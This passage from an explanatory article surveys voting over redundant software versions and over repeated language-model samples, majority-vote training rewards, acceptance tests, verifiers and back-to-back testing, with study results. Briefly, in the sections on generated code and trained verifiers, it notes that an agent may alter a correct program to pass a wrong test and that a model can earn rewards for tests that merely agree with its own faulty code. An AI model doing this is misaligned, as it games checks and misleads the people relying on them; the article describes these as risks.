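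*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for language models when there are two possible answers, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives them for any number. Ai and colleagues also simulated four independent models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. With two possible answers, the unweighted vote was right 85.1% of the time, the best model 90.3% and the weighted vote 91.4%. With four possible answers, the unweighted vote was right 92.6% of the time, more often than the best model, and the weighted vote 94.9%.

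The gains were smaller with real models. Ai and colleagues combined GPT-4o with three open-weight models from 2024, estimating the weights from how often the models agreed, without an answer key. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was 89.3% for the unweighted vote, 90.4% for the weighted vote and 91.0% for the best model alone. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the unweighted vote was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%. Weighting couldn't remove a mistake that the stronger models shared. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), weighting the votes of nine model judges added only 0.2 percentage points on one dataset.

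### Which rule to use

For a yes-or-no question and an odd number of versions, majority and consensus voting give the same result, so the choice is between counting votes equally and weighting them. When more answers are possible, consensus voting can pick a correct answer that lacks a majority, provided the wrong votes are spread across different answers. A developer can check this by measuring, on test questions, how often the most common answer is correct when it lacks a majority. If it is usually wrong, adding more versions will not help.

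Whether to weight votes depends on how much the versions differ in reliability. If they are about equally reliable, small differences in their estimated reliabilities are mostly noise, and equal votes are simpler. If one version is far more reliable than the rest, the first comparison to make is between the vote and that version alone. Weights are most useful between these cases, when some versions are more reliable than others but none dominates.

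The choice of voting rule may depend mainly on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer. A railway signal can turn red when its computers disagree, so majority voting is useful there because it gives no answer without a majority. An aircraft's flight controls need some command at every moment, so a guess may be better than none. *Experimental comparison of voting algorithms in cases of disagreement*, by Bass, Latif-Shabgahi and Bennett, tested seven voting algorithms on a simulated three-version system with several errors injected at once. Majority and plurality voting produced the fewest catastrophic errors. McAllister and colleagues recommend random tie-breaking only where a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer.

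Leung's method can make this choice explicit by requiring a minimum probability of being correct before the adjudicator returns an answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is 9, the minimum is 90%, so the adjudicator should withhold answer A in the two-answer example above, which has an 89% probability of being correct. But the calculation assumes that versions fail independently. If they share mistakes, the calculated probability will be too high, and a system that answers only above 90% may be wrong much more than 10% of the time.

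## Voting over repeated samples from one model

The easiest way to get several versions from a language model is to ask it the same question several times. This procedure, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, and run it several times at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so the samples would be practically identical.
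2. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the most common answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They expected correct chains of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones, which can go wrong in many different ways. They took 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single answer at temperature zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

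### What more samples can and cannot do

For a given question, a model gives each possible answer with some probability. With more samples, the vote shares approach those probabilities, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this and shows that the chance of any other result falls exponentially with the number of samples. Accuracy on a set of questions therefore converges to the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct.

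Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is right 80% of the time on 70 of them and 10% of the time on the other 30. For simplicity, assume all wrong answers to a question are the same.

| Samples per question | Accuracy on the 70 | Accuracy on the 30 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 66.2% |
| 15 | 99.6% | below 0.01% | 69.7% |
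| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A single sample gets, on average, 56 of the 70 easier questions right and three of the 30 harder ones. With enough samples, the vote gets all of the 70 right and none of the 30, because a common wrong answer outvotes the occasional correct one on the harder questions. If the wrong answers to those questions were spread evenly over 20 values, each would come up only 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the correct answer, and the vote would eventually get all 100 questions right.

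Although single samples are right 59% of the time, the accuracy of the vote does not approach 100%, because the samples' errors are not independent across questions. The Condorcet theorem, which would otherwise imply that result, assumes independent voters. The samples are independent once the question is fixed, because the model generates each one afresh. But if one sample fails on a randomly chosen question, that question is probably one of the 30, and a second sample will fail on it 66% of the time, compared with 41% for questions in general.

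Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the resulting failure correlation, phi, as the variance of the model's success rate across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. In the example, phi is 0.1029/0.2419, or about 0.43, even though no sample influences another.

They also tested voting on 13 open-weight models, with up to 30 samples per question. On GSM8K, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the questions. Voting closed almost none of this gap. Across their benchmarks, a calculation that treated the samples for each question as independent predicted the vote's accuracy to within 0.5 points on average. However, their prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, so most of the models could not reach an answer through different lines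 of reasoning, which self-consistency relies on.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With 64 samples, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, both small models. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when accuracy falls on most questions because voting can add more points on a question than it can remove. A wrong answer can be more likely than the correct one only if the correct one has a probability below 50%, so no question can lose more than 50 points. But with four options, the correct answer can be the most likely with a probability just over 25%, and voting can then add almost 75 points. The largest changes Bahuguna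 observed were a loss of 47 points and a gain of 70.

### What voting adds to reasoning models

Developers now train many models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and these models get many more questions right on the first attempt. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting has therefore become wasteful. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples.

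Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is only one extra correct answer. A second model chose the most consistent response, so its mistakes may also have affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.6 points, but this removed four fifths of its remaining errors, which could justify the extra samples where errors have serious consequences.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared reasoning models with other models, using eight samples per question. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and in both groups voting eliminated about a quarter of the errors in single samples.

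The study included two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Reasoning made their wrong answers more likely to match. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average over both models and five benchmarks. With reasoning, voting therefore had fewer errors to correct, but the remaining ones were harder to outvote.

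### How many samples to take

The number of samples needed depends mainly on how far the most likely answer leads the others. With two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time needs seven samples for the vote to be right at least 95% of the time, while a model that is right 55% of the time needs about 270. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that sampling temperature affects both how quickly the vote converges and the accuracy it converges to, because temperature changes the probabilities of the answers.

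Taking a fixed number of samples wastes computation on questions where one answer takes a clear lead immediately. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, stops sampling once the lead looks secure. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) sets out its stopping rule, which uses only the vote counts of the two leading answers. The rule first treats every possible split between them as equally likely. After each sample, it recalculates the probability that the leader's true share of their combined votes is above one half, and it stops when this probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it stops at four votes to none or six votes to one. Loo cites results in which this method cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 while lowering accuracy by less than 0.1%.

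*BARS* (2026) describes an even simpler rule, which stops when the last few answers are all the same. But checking for a lead after every sample makes it more likely that a chance lead will end the vote too early, so some newer methods use thresholds that account for this. *CITE* (2026) presents a test of whether a given answer is the model's most likely one. The test stays valid however often the user checks, and it doesn't require the answer to have a majority. In several of the experiments, the leading answer had only 20% to 30% of the votes, and the rest were split among thousands of other answers.

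A secure lead shows only that more samples would probably not change the result. In the example with 100 questions, the first four samples all give the same wrong answer on 66% of the 30 harder questions, but all give the correct answer on only 41% of the other 70. Adaptive-Consistency would therefore stop soonest on the questions that the model usually gets wrong.

### Weighting samples by confidence

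The weighted voting rules for software count each version's vote according to its past reliability. Repeated samples from one model all have the same past reliability, so any weights must come from the individual samples, usually from the probabilities that the model assigned to words as it wrote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses these probabilities to give each chain of reasoning a confidence score, then weights its vote by that score. It can also discard all but the most confident 10% of the chains before the vote.

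Weighting alone has added little accuracy. When Wang and colleagues weighted each sample by its probability, adjusted for length, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, and found no significant improvement in any. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

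Discarding samples may work better than weighting them. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence scores of this type barely changed the result of a vote over 128 chains, except when only the top 10%, about 13 chains, were counted. The original experiments with this filter started from 512 chains and kept about 51, so the method takes a lot of computation.

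Bahuguna's measurements suggest why the probability of the final answer is a poor weight. In the median Qwen2.5-7B sample that disagreed with the most common answer to its question, the model gave the option letter it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next option. The model had already written its reasoning by then, and the letter followed from it. A sample whose reasoning had gone wrong could therefore look just as certain as a correct one.

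### Vote share as a measure of confidence

In the example with 100 questions, an answer's share of the vote is a badly misleading estimate of the probability that it is correct, because the correct winners get about 80% of the votes and the wrong winners get about 90%.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined vote shares in 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. Majority answers with higher vote shares were more likely to be correct, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80% of the samples agreed, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 28% of the time at that level of agreement when prompted to reason first.

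GPT-4.1 gave the same answer across repeated samples more often than the smaller model did, but it was no more accurate. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with known versions and found the same pattern. Some of the agreement came from the models' bias toward options in certain positions, which a developer can detect by shuffling the options.

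Results were more favourable in Althoubi's tests of the Qwen3 models, where correct answers had higher vote shares than incorrect ones in 92% to 96% of comparisons on MATH-500 and in 80% to 90% on the other benchmarks. Vote share was the best single signal in the study. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose with vote share across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that the share is not itself a probability of being correct.

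These findings are compatible, because a measure can rank answers well and still overstate or understate their accuracy. The direction of the error can also differ between subjects. In groups of model agents, *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that vote share tended to understate accuracy on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and to overstate it on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Before accepting every answer with at least 80% of the votes, a developer therefore has to measure how often such answers from the same model are correct on similar questions with known answers.

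Vote share was also a poor guide to when voting would help. Bahuguna tried a rule that took eight samples, accepted an answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. The rule used only 40 to 46 samples on average, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always using 64, so it saved computation but did not avoid the harm from voting. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy from 36.9% to 48.6%, though Bahuguna estimates that part of this gain comes from fitting random variation.

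### Majority answers as a training reward

Researchers can also use majority answers to train a model on questions without an answer key. In 2022, Huang and colleagues trained a model to imitate its own chains of reasoning that had reached the majority answer. In 2025, several groups instead used the majority answer to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of these samples, each of which receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The process then repeats with the updated model.

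On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. Single answers from the trained model were also right more often than a vote over 64 samples from the original model, so training did more than teach the model to reproduce its first votes. The benefit depends heavily on the task. On GPQA Diamond, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the method added 21.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 but only 0.3 on SynLogic, a set of logic problems on which the model started at 1.5%.

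When the majority is wrong, the reward goes to a wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes. The vote can miss the model's most likely answer because of an unlucky set of samples, which happens less often as more samples are drawn. The most likely answer can also be wrong itself, in which case drawing more samples makes the wrong label more certain.

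Training can then entrench the mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 90% and the correct one at 10%, and each round of training doubles the wrong answer's odds. After five rounds, the correct answer's probability is about 0.3%, so the model will rarely produce it when sampled for a later vote.

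Zuo and colleagues offer one reason why training can succeed despite many wrong labels. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most didn't match the wrong label and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because when a label is wrong, every sample that receives a reward is wrong too.

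Wilson, Huang and Huang give a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Each update combines many questions, which all change the same weights. At normal batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, 76 questions had wrong majority answers, but the combined update still favoured correct answers on 82% of them. Wrong labels tended to push the weights in unrelated directions and cancel out, while correct labels pushed in a common direction.

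The errors stop cancelling out when they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, the average direction of training stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a rule that chose the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones badly distorted the direction. Even without such a rule, training on true labels produced higher final accuracy than training on majority answers.

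Long training on majority answers can also make a model worse. When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems, its accuracy first rose about as much as with true labels, then fell while the majority reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, this happened after about 1,000 updates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model, after 846 updates, gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated science questions, even where its written reasoning had reached the correct result. Because all the samples agreed, they all received the full reward.

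Training on a small set of questions appears safer. In He and colleagues' experiments, sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse within 600 updates, while sets of 512 or more did. They also trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model's samples converged on wrong answers to those problems, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems.

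## Adding an acceptance test to the vote

A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the versions or samples share. An acceptance test, which checks each output separately, can reject an answer that every version gives. But a test that contains the same mistake as the versions will accept their wrong answer.

### Three ways to combine versions with a test

The recovery block runs one version at a time and does not vote. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, describes how it works:

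1. Run the first version, keeping a record of everything it changes outside itself.
2. Apply the acceptance test to the result. If it passes, continue with the rest of the program.
3. If it fails, or if the version crashes or runs out of time, undo the changes and run the next version.
4. If no version passes, report a failure to the surrounding program, which may have a recovery block of its own.

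Melliar-Smith's design saves the old value of a variable just before a version first changes it, because copying the whole state of the system in advance would be too slow. The later versions are usually slower but simpler, and they may do less. For example, if two versions fail to add an item to a list, a third can leave the item out and log a warning, provided the list is still usable.

The consensus recovery block votes first:

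1. Run all the versions and put their outputs to a vote.
2. If the vote produces a winner, return it without testing it.
3. Otherwise, test the outputs one at a time and return the first that passes.
4. If none passes, report a failure.

In *Fault-Tolerant Software Reliability Modeling*, Scott, Gault and McAllister (1987) compared mathematical models of the consensus recovery block, the recovery block and N-version programming, and found the first to be the most reliable.

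Acceptance voting reverses the order. Vouk and McAllister trace it to a 1989 master's thesis by A. M. Athavale, who designed it for tasks with few possible answers:

1. Run all the versions.
2. Test every output and discard those that fail.
3. Vote among the rest. The majority is a majority of the remaining outputs, so a single survivor wins.

### One input through all three

Melliar-Smith gives an acceptance test for a program that sorts numbers. The test checks that the output is in ascending order and has the same sum as the input. This takes less computation than checking that every number in the input is also in the output.

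Suppose the input is 5, 2, 5, 3. Versions A and B drop repeated numbers and return 2, 3, 5. Version C correctly returns 2, 3, 5, 5.

| Procedure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery block | A fails the test because its sum is 10, not 15; B fails too; C passes | Correct |
| Consensus recovery block | A and B outvote C, and the test never runs | Wrong |
| Acceptance voting | A and B fail the test, which leaves only C | Correct |

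If B had instead returned 5, 5, 3, 2, all three outputs would have differed. The consensus recovery block would then have tested them, rejected A and B, and returned C's correct answer.

A test can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. This test would wrongly accept 1, 4, 5, 5, which is in order and adds up to 15. Rounding can make the sum of a list of decimals depend on the order in which they are added, so a test that requires the sums to match exactly may reject the correct answer from every version.

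The two errors affect the procedures differently. The next table assumes that three versions are each right 90% of the time and fail independently. The test makes each kind of error with the probability shown, and it always gives identical outputs the same verdict.

| Procedure | Two possible answers, test errors 1% | Two possible answers, test errors 10% | Wrong answers never match, test errors 1% | Wrong answers never match, test errors 10% |
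|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Recovery block | 98.8% | 89.0% | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| Consensus recovery block | 97.2% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Acceptance voting | 98.9% | 89.7% | 98.8% | 89.4% |

The recovery block and acceptance voting test every output they might return, so they fail whenever the test rejects the correct answer. With a mediocre test, both do worse than voting alone. The consensus recovery block runs the test only when the vote produces no winner, so even a mediocre test helps. But when there are only two possible answers, three versions always produce a majority, so the test never runs.

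### When the test has the same fault

Melliar-Smith calculated how often a recovery block returns a wrong result undetected. If each version produces a wrong result with probability f, and the test misses a fraction g of wrong results, the probability is about fg. Adding versions beyond the second hardly changes this, because the block returns the first result that passes the test, even if it is wrong.

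He then added faults that affect every version and the test alike. The total becomes about fg + F if these occur with probability F. If f is one in 1,000, g is one in 10 and F is one in 10,000, a single version with no test would give 11 wrong results in 10,000 runs and the recovery block would give two. Reducing g to one in 100 would lower the recovery block's figure only to 1.1, because the test cannot detect the shared faults.

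Melliar-Smith expected shared faults to dominate in flight-control software. Developers test such software thoroughly before release, and their tests probably include most of the checks in the acceptance test, so the faults that survive are mostly ones the acceptance test would also miss. He concluded that recovery blocks alone could not provide the reliability that flight control needs. Recovery blocks could still make program updates safer, with the new release running first and the old, thoroughly checked one in reserve.

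Vouk and McAllister could observe shared faults directly because their acceptance test was one of the 20 avionics programs they had used to compare voting rules. They removed that program from the pool and built systems of three, five and seven versions from the others. The reliability of the program used as the test ranged from 67% to 99.6% across runs.

The consensus recovery block was usually the most reliable procedure. It matched or beat the recovery block in most comparisons where both used the same acceptance test, and its advantage grew with the number of versions. Vouk and McAllister called it "surprisingly robust" to correlated failures. They counted the lack of an answer as a failure, as they did in their comparison of voting rules.

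One result suggests that the program serving as the test did share faults with the versions and may have failed on the same difficult inputs. In the five-version system where consensus voting was right in 475 of 500 cases, nine of those successes came from breaking ties at random. The consensus recovery block used the test to break those ties and failed in all nine cases.

The consensus recovery block could not help when an identical-and-wrong answer won the vote. This can happen even with a large output space because, as Vouk and McAllister (1990) point out in *Multi-Version Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, a shared fault can leave the voter with only two answers. With an odd number of versions, one of the two must have a majority, so the acceptance test doesn't run. A stricter voting rule can help when the wrong answer has only a plurality. In some systems,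 the consensus recovery block did better with majority voting than with consensus voting, because majority voting sent more of these cases to the test.

Acceptance voting was usually less reliable than the consensus recovery block. It did better when the versions produced few distinct answers and the test removed most of the wrong ones before the vote. The test in that comparison was 99.6% reliable. With a test that good, a developer should also consider using the test program's own output. Vouk and McAllister found that when versions differed greatly in reliability, the best version alone beat every combined procedure.

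### Programmers' checks compared with voting

A programmer can also put tests inside a program to check intermediate results. *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) compared such self-checks with voting. The researchers hired 24 graduate students from two American universities. Working alone, each student first designed checks from the specification of an aerospace program, then added checks to a program that someone else had written to that specification. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the errors that the checks detected with those that voting did.

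The self-checks revealed faults that a vote among 28 versions had not detected on a million random inputs. The researchers attributed this to the checks' access to the program's internal state, since a vote compares only final results. If a program calculates an intermediate value incorrectly but still returns the right final answer on every input tried, a check on that value can detect a fault that the vote would miss.

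The students differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some sensible checks missed errors because the students had put them in the wrong place, and many others reported errors that did not exist. Checks based only on the specification were generally less effective than those checks combined with ones written after reading the code. Reading the code showed the students where a calculation might go wrong, but it could also lead them to adopt the programmer's assumptions.

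*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, also found that different methods detect different faults. Most of the faults were detected by only one technique. Voting among untested versions might not improve reliability enough for use where reliability matters, and the study concluded that voting is no substitute for testing.

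### Tests for generated code

A coding agent that tries again after a failed test works much like a recovery block. However, the next version in a recovery block receives no evidence of the failure, whereas an agent usually sees which test failed and what the program returned. This helps the agent find the fault, but it also makes the next attempt depend on the last. If the test is wrong, the agent may change a correct program so that it passes.

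When people write the tests from the requirements, the tests and the program are less likely to contain the same mistake. But a language model often writes both. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran model-written tests on reference programs and counted 151 errors in the test suites. Many tests expected the wrong output, and this happened with all three models studied. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about 40–50% of the generated tests were usable.

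These errors are easier to notice than wrong acceptances, because they make a correct program fail. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often wrong acceptances happen when the same model writes the program and the tests. Five models each wrote ten programs for every task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers used reference tests to find programs that ran but gave wrong results. They discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests and for each task kept the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests, either with or without access to the faulty program.

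Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written before it detected 25%. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary faults. The comparison shows that a program can mislead the model that tests it, but tests written first still missed three quarters of the faults for reasons that remain unclear. The model may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times, or it may not have tried the right inputs.

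CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores programs and tests together, so it doesn't have to trust either. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Ask a model for many candidate programs and, separately, for many tests.
2. Run every program on every test.
3. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
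4. Rank the groups by both the number of programs they contain and the number of tests those programs pass, then choose a program from the top group.

Suppose a model writes ten leap-year programs, of which six omit the century rule and four are correct. It also writes seven tests, four for ordinary years and three for 1700, 1800 and 1900. If all the expected answers are right, each faulty program passes four tests and each correct one passes seven. A simple score multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so the correct group wins by 28 to 24 despite being the minority.

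If the tests were also written without the century rule, the six faulty programs pass all seven tests and score 42. The four correct programs pass only the tests for ordinary years and score 16. Joint scoring can therefore correct a mistake that is common among the programs but rare among the tests. If the mistake is common in both, the wrong answer wins by a larger margin than it would in a simple vote.

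*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement in reverse, to discard bad tests. It treats the programs and the tests as independent evidence. This would be a mistake in the second leap-year example, because most of the programs would fail a correct test for 1900, making the test look invalid.

Researchers still use CodeT. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) includes it among its methods for choosing a program, and uses the program with the highest model confidence when a task has no usable tests. The many extra tests can take a lot of computation. The 2026 comparison that describes the procedure generated up to 500 tests per problem on one benchmark, but only up to 100 on another, where the problems and programs were longer.

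### Trained verifiers

For many tasks, no one can write a test that a computer can run, but a model called a verifier can be trained to score answers instead. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. Their system generated many solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score.

A verifier learns from answers known to be right or wrong, so its training contains information that a vote lacks. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) applies this to code by training one model to write both programs and tests for them, using trusted reference tests to check the programs. Without the reference tests, the model could earn rewards for tests that merely agreed with its own faulty programs. But these tests exist only for the training tasks. On a new task, the same model writes both the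 program and the tests, so a misconception that training did not remove can affect both.

Even a verifier with independent errors becomes much less useful on hard questions. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model answering the questions is right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about 16% of the accepted answers are correct, because there are many more wrong answers to accept by mistake. A system that keeps sampling until an answer passes will usually return a wrong one in that case. A developer therefore has to measure the verifier's errors on questions as difficult as those the system will face.

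### Proof checkers

A proof checker checks a proof that a program satisfies a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the output must be for every permitted input. It applies fixed rules that do not depend on how the model interprets the task, so it rejects invalid proofs, however convincing they look. But a model that writes both the specification and the program may misinterpret the task the same way in both.

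*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) measured the gap between passing the checker and doing the whole task. Models wrote a specification and a program for each problem in four sets of 100. For one combination of model and method, only 21 of the 71 programs the checker accepted in the first set had a specification that covered every requirement. In the other sets, the figures were 55 of 68, 43 of 60 and 73 of 82.

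Smith's sorting proof had a gap of this kind, because it covered the order of the words but not whether any were missing. *VeriContest* (2026) looks for such gaps by giving specifications wrong outputs to reject. The outputs come from plausible but faulty programs written by a model, from small automatic changes to correct code, and from direct changes to correct outputs. This measures how often a specification accepts a wrong output, though only for the kinds of wrong output that someone thought to generate.

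Melliar-Smith compared testing, proof and recovery blocks in 1983 and found that the only assumption they shared was that the specification is correct. He recommended using all three, because each could catch faults that the others missed.

### Auditing the step where reasoning diverges

Written reasoning often has no formal specification and no test to run, but a checker can look for mistakes where two chains of reasoning diverge. If five chains agree for three steps and then split, at least one branch probably contains a mistake near the split. Checking the steps near the split is easier than judging five complete solutions.

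Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a procedure called AgentAuditor on this idea. It splits each chain into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so the chains form a tree that branches wherever they differ. At each branching point, a model acting as auditor receives the shared steps and the next few steps from each branch. It checks the facts, arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then chooses a branch to follow. The procedure can also keep several plausible branches open, because one bad early choice could discard the correct answer.

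The auditor can favour a branch just because more chains support it. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches in which the branch with more chains was sometimes the incorrect one.

AgentAuditor was tested in four multi-agent systems using small open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, it was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. A model that judged the complete chains did about as well as voting.

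The largest differences came on questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right:

| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K), only a minority right | Competition mathematics (AMC), only a minority right | GSM8K, majority right | AMC, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Model judging complete chains | 6.70% | 72.73% | 89.60% | 83.33% |
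| Model solving the problem again | 34.65% | 3.64% | 76.87% | 75.00% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.35% | 81.82% | 97.28% | 91.67% |

By definition, majority voting gets every question with a correct majority right and every question with a correct minority wrong. AgentAuditor recovered most of the correct minority answers but overruled some correct majorities. On GSM8K, it answers more questions correctly than majority voting if questions with a correct minority are at least about 4% as common as those with a correct majority. On AMC, the threshold is about 10%. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per question, compared with 1,762 for judging complete chains and 2,046 for solving the problem again.

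The gains were smaller for the stronger model. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points for a Llama model with three billion parameters, but only 0.4 to 0.7 for a Qwen model with seven billion, whose majority vote was already right 92% to 94% of the time.

The method also depends on the chains disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake, the tree has no branch leading to the correct answer. Even when a correct branch exists, the auditor is itself a language model and may make the same error that produced the wrong one. It may also favor reasoning that resembles its own.

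## Comparing versions before release: back-to-back testing

A system in service has to act on its versions' outputs even when they disagree. Before release, developers have time to find out which version is wrong and correct it. They can do this by back-to-back testing:

1. Write or obtain two or more versions of the program.
2. Generate many inputs, often at random, and run every version on each.
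3. Compare the outputs of every pair of versions.
4. Investigate each difference, correct the faults behind it and run the tests again.
5. Stop when the differences have disappeared or become rare enough.

In step 4, as Vouk and McAllister describe it, developers search all the versions for faults, even if only one disagreed with the rest. They therefore reread code that the tests alone gave them no reason to check.

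Back-to-back testing is appealing because nobody has to work out the right output for each input. A computer can compare millions of outputs, and people examine only the differences. But if all the versions give the same wrong answer, the comparison misses the error.

Suppose two versions each fail on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and on 40 of these they give the same wrong output:

| Inputs | Version A | Version B | Comparison |
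|---|---|---|---|
| 9,840 | right | right | agree |
| 60 | wrong | right | differ |
| 60 | right | wrong | differ |
| 40 | wrong | wrong, same output | agree |

Back-to-back testing reveals 120 failing inputs and misses 40. Once developers have fixed the faults it revealed, the two versions agree on all 10,000 inputs but are still wrong on the 40 it missed. Each version's failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, but running the corrected versions side by side in service would now detect no failures on these inputs, because both versions fail on the same 40.

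The example assumes that developers fix the visible faults without fixing the shared one. But a shared fault often makes the versions give the same wrong output on some inputs and different outputs on others, and one difference is enough to lead developers to it.

### How many inputs it takes

Vouk and McAllister give the probability that a random input reveals a failure as the probability that at least one version fails, multiplied by (1 − γ), where γ is the probability that the outputs match given that at least one version has failed. In the example, at least one version fails on 160 of the 10,000 inputs, and the outputs match on 40 of those 160, so the probability of revealing a failure is 0.016 × 0.75 = 0.012.

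If d is this probability, the number of random inputs needed to see at least one failure with confidence c is ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − d). For versions that each fail on one input in 200, a 99% chance requires:

| Test | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
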